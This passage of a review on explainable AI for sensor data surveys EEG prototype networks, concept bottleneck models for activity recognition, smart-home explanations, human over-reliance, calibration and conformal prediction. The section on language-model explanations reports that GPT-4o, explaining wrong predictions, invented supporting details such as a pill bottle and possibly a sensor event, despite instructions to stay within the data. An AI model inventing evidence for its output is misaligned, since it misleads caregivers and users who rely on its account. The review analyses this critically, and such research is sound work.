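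Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that such explanations work only if the network and the user judge similarity in the same way. They ran two experiments with prototype networks that identify birds. In the first, they took a photograph in which a network had correctly matched the bird's head to a prototype of a head, and changed part of the picture by amounts too small to see. The network still identified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before.

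Nobody is likely to tamper with an EEG in this way, so the second experiment is more worrying for hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on pictures of 200 bird species, after heavily compressing the pictures of 100 of them. The compression leaves traces that people hardly notice. When the researchers gave the networks uncompressed versions of test pictures from those 100 species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The networks had learned to use the traces as a shortcut, but their explanations had shown matching wings and heads, with nothing to suggest that compression mattered.

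The same could happen with EEG. If one hospital ward used a particular amplifier and treated most of the patients with GPD, a network might match that ward's recordings partly by the amplifier's noise. The clinician would see two recordings with sharp waves and assume the waves made them similar. Few nurses could spot a bad match between two EEGs, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that people may miss bad matches in medical images even though they easily spot them between birds.

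They don't reject prototype networks, and they accept that the explanations are usually understandable. They also report that training on deliberately altered images makes the similarities more robust but reduces the model's accuracy somewhat. A developer who wants trustworthy similarities may therefore have to accept lower accuracy, even after choosing an interpretable design.

Barnett and colleagues offer evidence that the similarities their network finds are medically meaningful. For each test recording, they found its ten nearest neighbours and counted how many had the same majority label. The average share was 71%, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures it was only 31%, so on average most of a seizure's neighbours came from other classes. Some of these may be borderline cases, and 31% is still about 20 times the share of seizures in the data. But neighbours can share a label without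 looking alike, and in the amplifier example they would share it for the wrong reason. The researchers also published examples whose neighbours resemble them in the height and spacing of the waves, which is closer to what a clinician needs, but they did not ask independent experts to rate the matches blind.

### Asking experts to judge the matches

Tang, Donnelly and colleagues ran a blind test in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*. Their 2025 model, ProtoEEG-kNN, looks for spikes, which are brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures and help doctors diagnose epilepsy. Eight experts labelled each one-second recording. They disagreed on about 81% of the recordings, so each label is the share of experts who saw a spike, such as 6/8.

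The researchers first trained a network with a limited number of prototypes, much like ProtoPMed-EEG. They then discarded the prototypes and let the model compare each new recording with all 12,411 training recordings. Its prediction is the average label of the ten most similar ones. If all eight experts saw a spike in four of the neighbours, six saw one in another four and four saw one in the last two, the prediction is

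$$\frac{4\times1+4\times0.75+2\times0.5}{10}=0.8.$$

This is easier to follow than 270 products, because the user can look at every recording that contributed to the answer.

Tang and colleagues also tried to make the similarity itself more understandable. For each of 37 channels $c$, they combine the usual comparison of learned features with comparisons of three properties that experts had recommended: the signal's range, its variance and its frequencies. The similarity between a new recording and stored recording $j$ is

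$$S_j=\sum_{c=1}^{37}w_c\left(\lambda_1 s^{\text{learned}}_{j,c}+\lambda_2 s^{\text{range}}_{j,c}+\lambda_3 s^{\text{variance}}_{j,c}+\lambda_4 s^{\text{frequency}}_{j,c}\right).$$

The $\lambda$ values determine how much each kind of comparison counts, and $w_c$ is the weight of the channel. To set the channel weights, the software gives SpikeNet, an existing black-box spike detector, one channel at a time and sets the others to zero. The familiar problem is that real recordings never look like that.

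Five specialists then ranked four candidate matches for each of 100 recordings with clear spikes, without knowing where each candidate came from. One candidate was a random recording with the same label, and the other three were the best matches from three models. Two of these models were Deep kNN, which also averages the labels of nearest neighbours but uses only learned features, and EEG-ProtoPNet, the researchers' network before they replaced its prototypes.

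| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | How often experts ranked its match first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeNet (black box) | 77.1% | 0.844 | – |
| Deep kNN | 77.2% | 0.805 | 37.0% |
| EEG-ProtoPNet | 80.2% | 0.866 | 5.2% |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 81.2% | 0.876 | 47.4% |
| Random recording with the same label | – | – | 10.4% |

The learned prototypes did worse than a random recording, even though the network that used them was more accurate than Deep kNN. This strongly supports Hoffmann and colleagues' objection, since the network predicted well while its measure of similarity made little sense to experts. ProtoPMed-EEG might do better in such a test because its prototypes and task are different, but its accuracy alone is no reason to expect this.

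The table also suggests that ProtoEEG-kNN's matches were better because it had more stored recordings to choose from, which was the main change between the two models. With thousands available, the model is more likely to find one that looks like the new recording. EEG-ProtoPNet already used range, variance and frequencies to measure similarity, so those properties can't have been enough to produce matches as good.

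The named properties had almost no effect on accuracy. Without them and the channel weights, the model's accuracy was 81.1% and its AUROC was 0.885, slightly higher than the full model's. Tang and colleagues write that both additions produce much closer matches, but they support this with an example, and the specialists did not rank matches from the reduced versions.

As with ProtoPMed-EEG, the higher accuracy should be treated with some caution. ProtoEEG-kNN starts from SpikeNet's trained weights, and the researchers did not test it on patients from another source or compare it with SpikeNet2, a newer black box introduced in *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* (2025).

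### Prototypes learned without labels

The way a network learns its prototypes may also affect how good they look to people. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on unlabelled electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The training adjusted 1,000 prototypes so that two recordings from the same patient would match them in similar patterns. The researchers introduced diagnoses only after this training, assigning each diagnosis 14 prototypes that responded much more strongly to recordings with it than to recordings without it. The software then replaced each prototype with the closest real example of its diagnosis and fitted a logistic regression to the similarities.

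Seven final-year medical students compared this network with one that had learned its prototypes directly from labelled data. They judged examples from 20 recordings without knowing which network had chosen them:

| | Prototypes learned without labels | Prototypes learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the full dataset | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Prototypes rated good examples of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
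| Prototypes rated convincing matches for the new recording | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The network with the better examples was slightly less accurate. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that help classification, whether or not they are typical of the disease. They conclude that researchers have to check, separately for every model, how closely its measure of similarity agrees with human judgement.

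Further training with labels raised the first network's AUROC to 0.911, the highest of the three. The students did not rate this version, and the extra training may have made its examples less typical. The students also saw only recordings that both networks had classified correctly, so their ratings can't show whether a doctor would notice a poor match when the network was wrong.

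## Activity recognition: predicting through named steps

With similar recordings and importance maps, the user still has to interpret the signal, and few people can interpret motion-sensor data. Another approach is to make the network first recognise steps with everyday names, such as "opens tap", and then infer the activity from them. Unlike the named components in the wristband study, which described a finished network, these steps are part of the network's calculation.

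### From signal to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out this design. A concept predictor $h$ turns the input $x$ into a list of scores, one for each concept. A label predictor $q$ then turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat y=q(h(x)).$$

The label predictor never receives the signal, so all the information it uses has to pass through the concept scores. This is the bottleneck.

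For training, every example needs a label $y$ and a yes or no, $c_j$, for each concept. In *joint* training, the software adjusts both parts together to minimize

$$L=L_{\text{label}}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_j,c_j).$$

The first term penalizes wrong labels and the second penalizes wrong concepts. A larger $\lambda$ gives the concepts more weight. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes two alternatives. *Independent* training fits the two parts separately, using the true concepts as inputs to the label predictor. *Sequential* training fits the concept predictor first, then trains the label predictor on the concept predictor's scores.

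Suppose a smartwatch model has the concepts "opens tap", "rubs hands" and "closes tap". Its label predictor computes

$$s=2c_1+5c_2+2c_3-6$$

and outputs "washing hands" if $s$ is above zero and "filling a glass" otherwise.

| Recording | Opens tap | Rubs hands | Closes tap | $s$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear recording | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | Washing hands |
| Loose watch | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.4 | Filling a glass |
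| Loose watch, after correction | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | Washing hands |

With the loose watch, the concept predictor misses the rubbing, so the label is wrong. A user who sees the three scores can find the mistake and set "rubs hands" to 1, which changes the label. Researchers call this a *concept intervention*. It corrects one prediction without retraining the model. An importance map provides no comparable way to correct a prediction.

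Interventions should work most predictably after independent training, because the label predictor has learned from true values of 0 and 1. After joint training, a score of 0.7 might be the usual "yes", so setting it to 1 could have too strong an effect. The difference may be small in practice, since *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tested interventions on both types of model and found similar results.

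Koh and colleagues used concept bottleneck models to grade osteoarthritis and identify bird species, and the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. Activity recognition has an added difficulty because the order of the steps can matter.

### Learning the order of steps

A nurse who tests a patient's blood sugar and then cleans the patient follows good practice, but the opposite order is unhygienic. A list of yes-or-no concepts is the same for both orders, so *X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network that predicts a sequence of concepts.

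They tested it on three datasets. The first came from accelerometers on eight nurses, who carried out six procedures such as drawing blood. The researchers joined segments of these recordings in preset orders to make five longer activities. They used data from six nurses for training and from the other two for testing. They made the second, a restaurant dataset, in the same way from sound clips of 11 steps, such as chopping vegetables. Only the third dataset, Opportunity, contains continuous recordings of whole activities, such as making a sandwich. Its participants wore motion sensors on their arms and back.

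X-CHAR extracts features from each sensor with convolutional filters and combines them. A recurrent layer then gives every concept a probability at each time step. Another small network predicts the activity from these probabilities.

It is tedious to mark exactly when each step begins and ends, so Jeyakumar and colleagues train the network on the order alone. They use a method from sequence modelling called *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC). It considers every way in which the known sequence could fit the recording, and adds up the probabilities:

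$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{a}\prod_{t}p_t(a_t\mid x).$$

Each $a$ is a possible alignment, which assigns every time step a concept or a blank, where a blank means that no concept applies. Repeats and blanks are then removed.

For example, suppose the known sequence is "opens tap, rubs hands" (O, R) and the recording has three time steps with these probabilities:

| Time step | O | R | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
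| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments reduce to the sequence O, R. Their probabilities are 0.168 for OOR, 0.280 for ORR, 0.112 for O–R, 0.080 for OR– and 0.021 for –OR, and they total 0.661. Training pushes this total towards 1 and gives equal weight to predicting the right activity.

For each prediction, X-CHAR shows the user the most probable sequence of steps. It also finds the most similar sequence among the training recordings that the network assigned to a different activity. For example, if the detected steps are oral care, then cleaning, then blood glucose, the network predicts "unsanitary". The nearest alternative might be oral care, then blood glucose, then cleaning, which counts as proper patient cleaning. The user can see from this that swapping the last two steps would change the label.

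The table gives macro F1 on the three datasets. The last column is the share of steps that X-CHAR identified correctly.

| Dataset | Same network without a bottleneck | X-CHAR | Two parts trained separately | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.927 | 0.924 | 89.4% |
| Opportunity | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.796 | 0.773 | 67.4% |
| Restaurant | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.927 | 0.903 | 97.7% |

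Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth". Two of their datasets could hardly have shown one, though, because the team defined the nurse and restaurant activities by the order of the steps, so the steps contain everything needed to predict the label. The Opportunity dataset is a better test, and the bottleneck lowered the score on it by only 0.002. But the test data came from a single person, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

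The researchers recruited 75 participants through Mechanical Turk to find out which explanations people prefer. Each question showed a prediction with two explanations, and participants chose the one they thought was easier to understand and explained the prediction better. They chose X-CHAR's explanation 72% to 88% of the time when the alternative was a Grad-CAM map or a set of similar recordings, and 76% to 85% of the time when the alternative also used concepts. Participants clearly preferred X-CHAR, but they never had to predict what the network would do or spot a mistake.

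### Incomplete lists and hidden information

A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts leaves out something needed to tell activities apart. If the only concepts were "opens tap" and "closes tap", washing hands and filling a glass would get the same scores. If the two activities were equally common, a label predictor given only correct yes-or-no answers for these concepts could do no better than guess between them.

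In joint training, a network can avoid this loss by encoding extra information in its concept scores. For example, it might score "opens tap" at 0.90 before hand washing and at 0.99 before filling a glass. Both scores mean "yes" to the user, but the label predictor can tell them apart. This is *leakage*, and it makes the explanation misleading because the prediction depends on information that the concept's name doesn't describe. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) among the researchers who demonstrated it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports a related problem. It used post-hoc methods to find which parts of the input the concepts depended on, and found nothing that matched the concepts' meaning.

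The ordinary concept bottleneck in Jeyakumar and colleagues' comparison seems to have leaked on the nurse data. According to the researchers, it shows only which steps are present, but different activities can contain the same steps in different orders. Checking vital signs, then oral care, then cleaning counts as patient cleaning, while checking vital signs, then cleaning, then oral care counts as unsanitary. The two drip procedures overlap in the same way. If all the orders that the researchers list for an activity are equally common, a model given only which steps were present, and not their order, could label at most 72% of the recordings correctly. The bottleneck's reported F1 of 0.924 requires an accuracy of at least 85%. Unless the researchers' version passed on more than one score per step, the scores must have contained hidden information about order. The restaurant data give a similar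 result, with a limit of 77% and an F1 of 0.903.

X-CHAR could also leak information, because the user sees only three or four names while the network that predicts the activity receives the whole table of probabilities. For a two-minute nurse recording, the table holds about 720 numbers, one for each of six concepts at about 120 time steps. On Opportunity, X-CHAR got a third of the steps wrong and still predicted activities almost as well as the network without a bottleneck. The steps it got right may have been enough, or the table may have contained other useful information.

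Jeyakumar and colleagues checked whether their explanations were faithful in two ways. First, they found that no two test recordings with the same sequence of steps received different labels. Second, when they added a little noise, the sequence stayed the same whenever the label did. The first check is reassuring for the nurse data, where only 16 sequences exist. It is easier to pass on the Opportunity dataset, because 17 different steps allow so many sequences that few recordings are likely to share one.

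The simplest remedy for leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every score to 0 or 1, so that the label predictor can't use small differences between scores. This can reduce accuracy. The separately trained version of X-CHAR scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower than the joint one, probably partly because its concept predictions were worse. It identified only 76% of the nurses' steps correctly. Adding a separate channel for whatever the named concepts leave out may restore the accuracy, but part of the decision then has no explanation.

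Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, also take into account that concepts tend to occur together. If a user corrects "opens tap", the model can also raise the score for "closes tap". Users then have to make fewer corrections, but this doesn't make the list of concepts more complete.

Labeling the concepts also takes work. CTC removes the need to mark when each step happens, but someone still has to list the steps in every training recording. Developers have to decide which steps to include before they know what the network will need.

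### Smart homes: from sensors to pictures to sentences

In smart homes, many sensor readings already have a plain meaning, so nobody has to label the concepts. For example, a magnetic sensor on a drawer shows when the drawer is open. *DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) turns such readings into pictures. Each row stands for a condition, such as "the stove is on", and a bar in the row marks when it was true. A convolutional network then predicts the activity from the picture.

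A post-hoc method or the network itself produces a heat map of the picture. A condition counts as important if at least one pixel in its row exceeds a threshold, and simple rules turn the important conditions into a sentence. For example, the user might read that the system predicted "eating" because the person was sitting at the dining table and moving their hands repeatedly. Arrotta and colleagues compared several ways of producing the heat maps, and users found the prototype-based one the most effective.

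The sentence leaves out some of what the heat map shows. Jeyakumar and colleagues found that it didn't show when the order or absence of steps mattered, and that it could omit an important step that fell just below the threshold. In their user study, DeXAR still came second among the explanations that used concepts.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) reran a slightly modified DeXAR on two public datasets. It reached a weighted F1 (an average in which common activities count for more) of 0.86 on MARBLE, a dataset with 12 people. On recordings from two other homes, it reached 0.96 and 0.72. F1 varied widely between activities. On MARBLE, it was 0.99 for watching television and 0.36 for clearing the table.

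The researchers did not run a conventional deep network on the same data, so the results don't show whether DeXAR's design reduces accuracy. The results may also be too optimistic. Neighbouring windows share 80% of their readings, and the researchers don't report whether such windows could fall on both sides of the split between training and test data. Each of the two other homes had only one resident, so the training data already included that person's habits.

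*GNN-XAR* (Fiori, Mor and colleagues, 2025) represents a home's sensor events as a graph instead of a picture, so its explanations can mark both the events that mattered and the connections between events that mattered.

### Activities absent from the training data

*Zero-shot* models are designed to recognise activities for which they have no recorded sensor data, using other information about those activities. *SEZ-HARN* (De Silva, Wickramanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses videos for this purpose and explains each prediction with an animated stick figure.

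The method starts with about ten videos of each activity, mostly from public sites such as YouTube. An existing video network turns each video into a list of numbers, and the average of an activity's lists is its *class vector*. A recurrent network learns to turn motion-sensor recordings into lists close to the right class vector. To recognise activities absent from the training recordings, the model compares a new recording's list with those activities' class vectors and picks the best match. A decoder also turns the list into an animation of 12 body points.

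The table shows average accuracy over the unseen activities. TEZARNet is the best black-box competitor in the comparison.

| Dataset | TEZARNet | SEZ-HARN |
|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 58.3% | 55.2% |
| DaLiAc | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| UTD-MHAD | 32.6% | 32.5% |
| MHEALTH | 40.4% | 46.7% |

SEZ-HARN scores three points lower than TEZARNet on PAMAP2, six points higher on MHEALTH, and ties with it on the other two datasets. Making the model explainable therefore did not consistently reduce accuracy, although the researchers took TEZARNet's figures from its original paper instead of rerunning it. They also left out *ZeroHAR*, a newer black-box model that uses information about the sensors as well as the activities. SEZ-HARN is wrong at least four times in ten on three of the four datasets, so its users would need help recognising its mistakes.

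The model calculates the label and the animation separately from the same list of numbers, so the animation is not a bottleneck and the two can disagree. De Silva and colleagues measured this disagreement by finding the training activity that each animation most resembled. They then checked whether that activity belonged to the same broad group, such as "walking" or "sports", as the predicted one.

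| Dataset | Animation fits the prediction when it is right | Animation fits the prediction when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 87.8% | 73.3% |
| DaLiAc | 95.8% | 50.2% |
| MHEALTH | 92.3% | 66.6% |
| UTD-MHAD | 57.1% | 31.4% |

The animation fits the predicted label less well when the prediction is wrong, so a mismatch could be a useful warning. If the label is "ironing" and the figure is walking, the user has a reason to doubt the label. But most wrong predictions on PAMAP2 still come with an animation that matches the wrong label, which could make the error more convincing.

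Even a matching animation explains only part of the prediction. For "ascending stairs", De Silva and colleagues expect the figure to resemble an activity from the training data, such as ordinary walking. That resemblance can show why the model predicted a kind of walking, but not why it predicted stairs.

In the user study, 53 volunteers watched 13 animations and tried to name the broad group each one belonged to. They did well on four of the five groups, but most answers for household chores were wrong. Their confidence in correct answers averaged around 4 out of 5. The study shows that people can usually tell what the figure is doing, but it doesn't test whether the animation helps them decide if the prediction is right.

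### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a list of sensor events into much smoother text than DeXAR's fixed rules can. Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues tested two ways of using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. In the first, DeXAR predicts the activity and selects the important events, and GPT-4o only writes the explanation. In the second, GPT-4o receives all the events, predicts the activity and explains the prediction.

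GPT-4o predicted activities fairly well without any training data from the homes. Its weighted F1 on MARBLE was 0.80, compared with DeXAR's 0.86. In the two other homes, it scored 0.97 and 0.75, slightly higher than DeXAR.

The researchers then asked people on Mechanical Turk to rate explanations from 1 to 5, and 247 participants remained after attention checks. GPT-4o's rewriting of DeXAR's events got the highest ratings, followed closely by GPT-4o's explanations of its own predictions. DeXAR's original sentences came last on both datasets.

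All the predictions in the survey were correct, so participants never saw a GPT-4o explanation of a mistake. In one example from the article, DeXAR predicted "taking medicines" when the person was watching television. DeXAR's own sentence mentions only hand gestures and the dining room, an obviously thin reason. GPT-4o's version adds that the hand movements suggest the person was handling "a medicine bottle or a pill", although no sensor had detected either. In another example, DeXAR made the same wrong prediction for someone who was cooking. GPT-4o's explanation was that the television was on and that people might take their medicine in a relaxed setting.

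The researchers had told GPT-4o not to add anything that the data didn't directly support, but in one of their illustrations it may have invented a sensor event. The input lists only that the stove was on and that someone was in the kitchen, yet the explanation begins with about six seconds of hand movements. The article may instead have paired the explanation with the wrong input.

GPT-4o has more information when it also makes the prediction, and Fiori and colleagues suggest that its explanation may then be more accurate. But they didn't test whether the events GPT-4o mentions affected its choice, for example by removing those events and checking whether the predicted activity changed. Newer models may follow the instruction better, although more fluent text could make an unsupported claim harder to notice.

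### Can a language model judge explanations?

User surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to score explanations. One earlier method compares an explanation with logical rules about which events belong to which activity. Experts have to write these rules by hand, and the rules may not cover every home. *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (2024) replaces the rules with a language model's general knowledge of everyday life. According to Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, the model's evaluations came very close to those of a user survey.

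Agreement with a survey shows that the language model can predict which explanations people like, but not that an explanation is faithful, because neither the people nor the language model has access to what the classifier computed. In the medicine example, a judge might well prefer GPT-4o's version because it connects the events to the prediction more convincingly.

Kundu and colleagues call evaluation a persistent challenge for the field and note that many researchers still judge explanations by looking at them. They describe a more rigorous study, which changed the positions of individual joints in recordings of people's skeletons. It found that Grad-CAM and an older method, CAM, gave nearly identical explanations, and that an explanation's stability under these changes was a better indicator of its reliability than a faithfulness measure based on predictions. However, an explanation can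 be stable without reflecting the sensor data. For example, a system that always explained "taking medicines" with a pill bottle would be perfectly stable, even in a home with no sensor that could detect one.

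## Deciding when to rely on a prediction

An explanation that mentions a pill bottle no sensor detected could persuade a caregiver to accept a wrong prediction. Surveys often measure how much people trust a system, but trust is a feeling, and people can trust a model that is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is the behavior of accepting a model's correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *over-reliance*, which is accepting a wrong prediction, from *under-reliance*, which is rejecting a correct one. It also describes an earlier experiment that made people stop and think, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. This reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted fewer correct predictions. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted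 least, so a high trust rating is poor evidence that a system helps its users.

### How a careful user can lower accuracy

Suppose a model labels 100 windows and gets 85 right. A user checks all the labels, corrects 6 of the 15 wrong ones and changes 8 of the right ones to wrong ones. That leaves 85 + 6 − 8 = 83 correct labels, two fewer than if the user had accepted every prediction. The user over-relied on the model by accepting 9 of its 15 wrong predictions (60%) and under-relied on it by rejecting 8 of its 85 correct ones (about 9%).

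If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ the share of its errors that the user repairs and $u$ the share of its correct answers that the user overturns, checking raises accuracy only when

$$r(1-a) > u\,a.$$

When a model is 85% accurate, a user who overturns one in ten of its correct answers must fix at least 57% of its errors to avoid lowering overall accuracy. If the model is 95% accurate, the same user would lower accuracy even by fixing every error. Checking predictions therefore becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless people can tell which ones to doubt.

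A user who rejects a wrong prediction may still replace it with another wrong one. A sleep specialist might reject N2 and choose N1 when the right answer is REM. The formula also counts all errors equally, but missing a seizure may be much worse than raising a false alarm, so a user who lowers accuracy slightly could still improve a patient's care.

### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

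The user studies described so far leave this question open. Turek reported that explanations in DARPA's program helped more when the AI was wrong, but gave no effect sizes. The eight clinicians who tested ProtoPMed-EEG saw its predictions and explanations together.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out a flaw in many earlier experiments. The AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it would have raised their scores. In one of their examples, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

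To avoid this, they chose test questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases.

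On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. Phrases picked by a researcher helped no more than phrases picked by software, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the only reason for the lack of benefit.

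The averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes there, so they may have learned to be suspicious.

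All three tasks used text that the participants could read for themselves, so users of sensor models may find it even harder to notice that an explanation is wrong.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Professional training does not guarantee that people will know when to rely on a prediction. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the study covered 13 US states and included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone.

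According to the summary in PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used a standard model with image-based explanations. Deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from e-HAIL at the University of Michigan, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer debugging the model could have used this warning to find the shortcut. But the clinicians had to notice it while making a diagnosis, work out what the highlighted area meant and then disregard the model's advice. The experiment used written cases, so clinicians might behave differently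 at the bedside, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to examine explanations more closely when they have less time.

### What larger reviews of the evidence show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The difference was −0.23 in *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. Combinations did better than the stronger of the two when that was the people, and worse when it was the AI.

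The same researchers have since automated the process. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

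The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI improved people's performance more when it provided an explanation. The review compared different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Bansal and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and do not claim that explanations caused the larger improvement. Improvement over people working alone also doesn't show that people relied on the AI appropriately, since blindly following an accurate AI would produce the same improvement.

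The review covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple classifiers, so its figures may not apply to a seizure detector. People checked its automated process only on a small scale, so errors may remain. Still, two largely separate sets of studies agree that adding a person to an accurate model often makes the final decisions worse than the model's own, which makes this main result more convincing.

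### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of being right. They may skip an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task, and they will use it more if it makes checking the prediction much easier than solving the problem alone.

In one experiment, participants had to decide which of four exits from a maze was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could find the mistake.

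In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones, which people could solve by themselves with moderate effort. In later experiments, easier explanations reduced over-reliance more than difficult ones, such as a route written out as "left, up, right". Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

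The experiments show that explanations can help even when nothing forces people to think, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. Its explanations always revealed the mistake, and everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall. An importance map of an EEG offers no such obvious check, because the user still has to interpret whatever it highlights.

Some explanations of sensor data are easier to check, more like a path through a maze. If an activity model outputs "opens tap, rubs hands, closes tap", the person who was at the sink can compare those steps with what happened. An engineer can compare the fault frequency predicted by the bearing model with the value from a formula, but the two can match even when the diagnosis is wrong. An easy check helps only if it tends to fail when the prediction is wrong.

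### Can users believe the confidence score?

Bansal and colleagues' participants gained as much from a confidence score alone as from a score with an explanation. But a score of 0.95 is useful only if the model is right about 95% of the time when it gives that score. The language model in the review tasks did not meet this standard at first, so the researchers corrected its scores using separate data before showing them to anyone.

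The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into groups with similar confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. These invented figures are for the model that gets 85 of 100 windows right:

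| Average confidence | Windows | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.068. The model is overconfident in every group, and a developer could correct this by replacing each group's confidence with its accuracy, such as 0.90 with 0.80. The correction doesn't require a new model or change the order of the three groups.

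Confidence scores need a low calibration error, but they also have to separate likely mistakes from likely successes. If the model classified 85 of 100 windows correctly and gave every window a confidence of 0.85, its calibration error would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which windows to check. Scores that are right on average can also be wrong for one group of people, such as patients whose tremor shakes the wristband.

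### Letting the model abstain

If confidence separates mistakes from successes, the model can *abstain* on doubtful windows and leave them to a person. In the example, the model abstains on the 10 windows where its confidence is below 0.8 and labels the other 90, getting 81 right (90%). If the person labels 8 of the 10 correctly, the total is 89, compared with 83 for the user who checked everything. The total improves because the person labels only windows where the model does badly and leaves its 81 correct answers unchanged.

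Bansal and colleagues' data show how this could work. For each kind of review, they split 50 test examples into a higher-confidence half and a lower-confidence half. The AI made one mistake in the higher half and seven in the lower. A person who checked only the lower half would have seen seven of the eight mistakes, along with 18 correct answers that they might have overturned.

In their experiment, one version of the system highlighted evidence for both possible answers instead of one when confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often on those examples. But people can doubt a prediction without knowing the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

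Abstention also requires someone who can take over the decision. A sleep laboratory can set aside doubtful epochs for a specialist to read the next morning. But a wristband worn at home must either wake a caregiver or stay silent, so abstaining on a possible seizure has the same effect as predicting either a seizure or no seizure.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single label with a set of labels, and comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The procedure needs a finished model and some labelled examples that the model did not see in training. For each example $i$, the software calculates

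$$s_i = 1-\hat p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high $s_i$ means that the model did badly. To cover the right label at least 90% of the time, the software sorts the $n$ scores and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.

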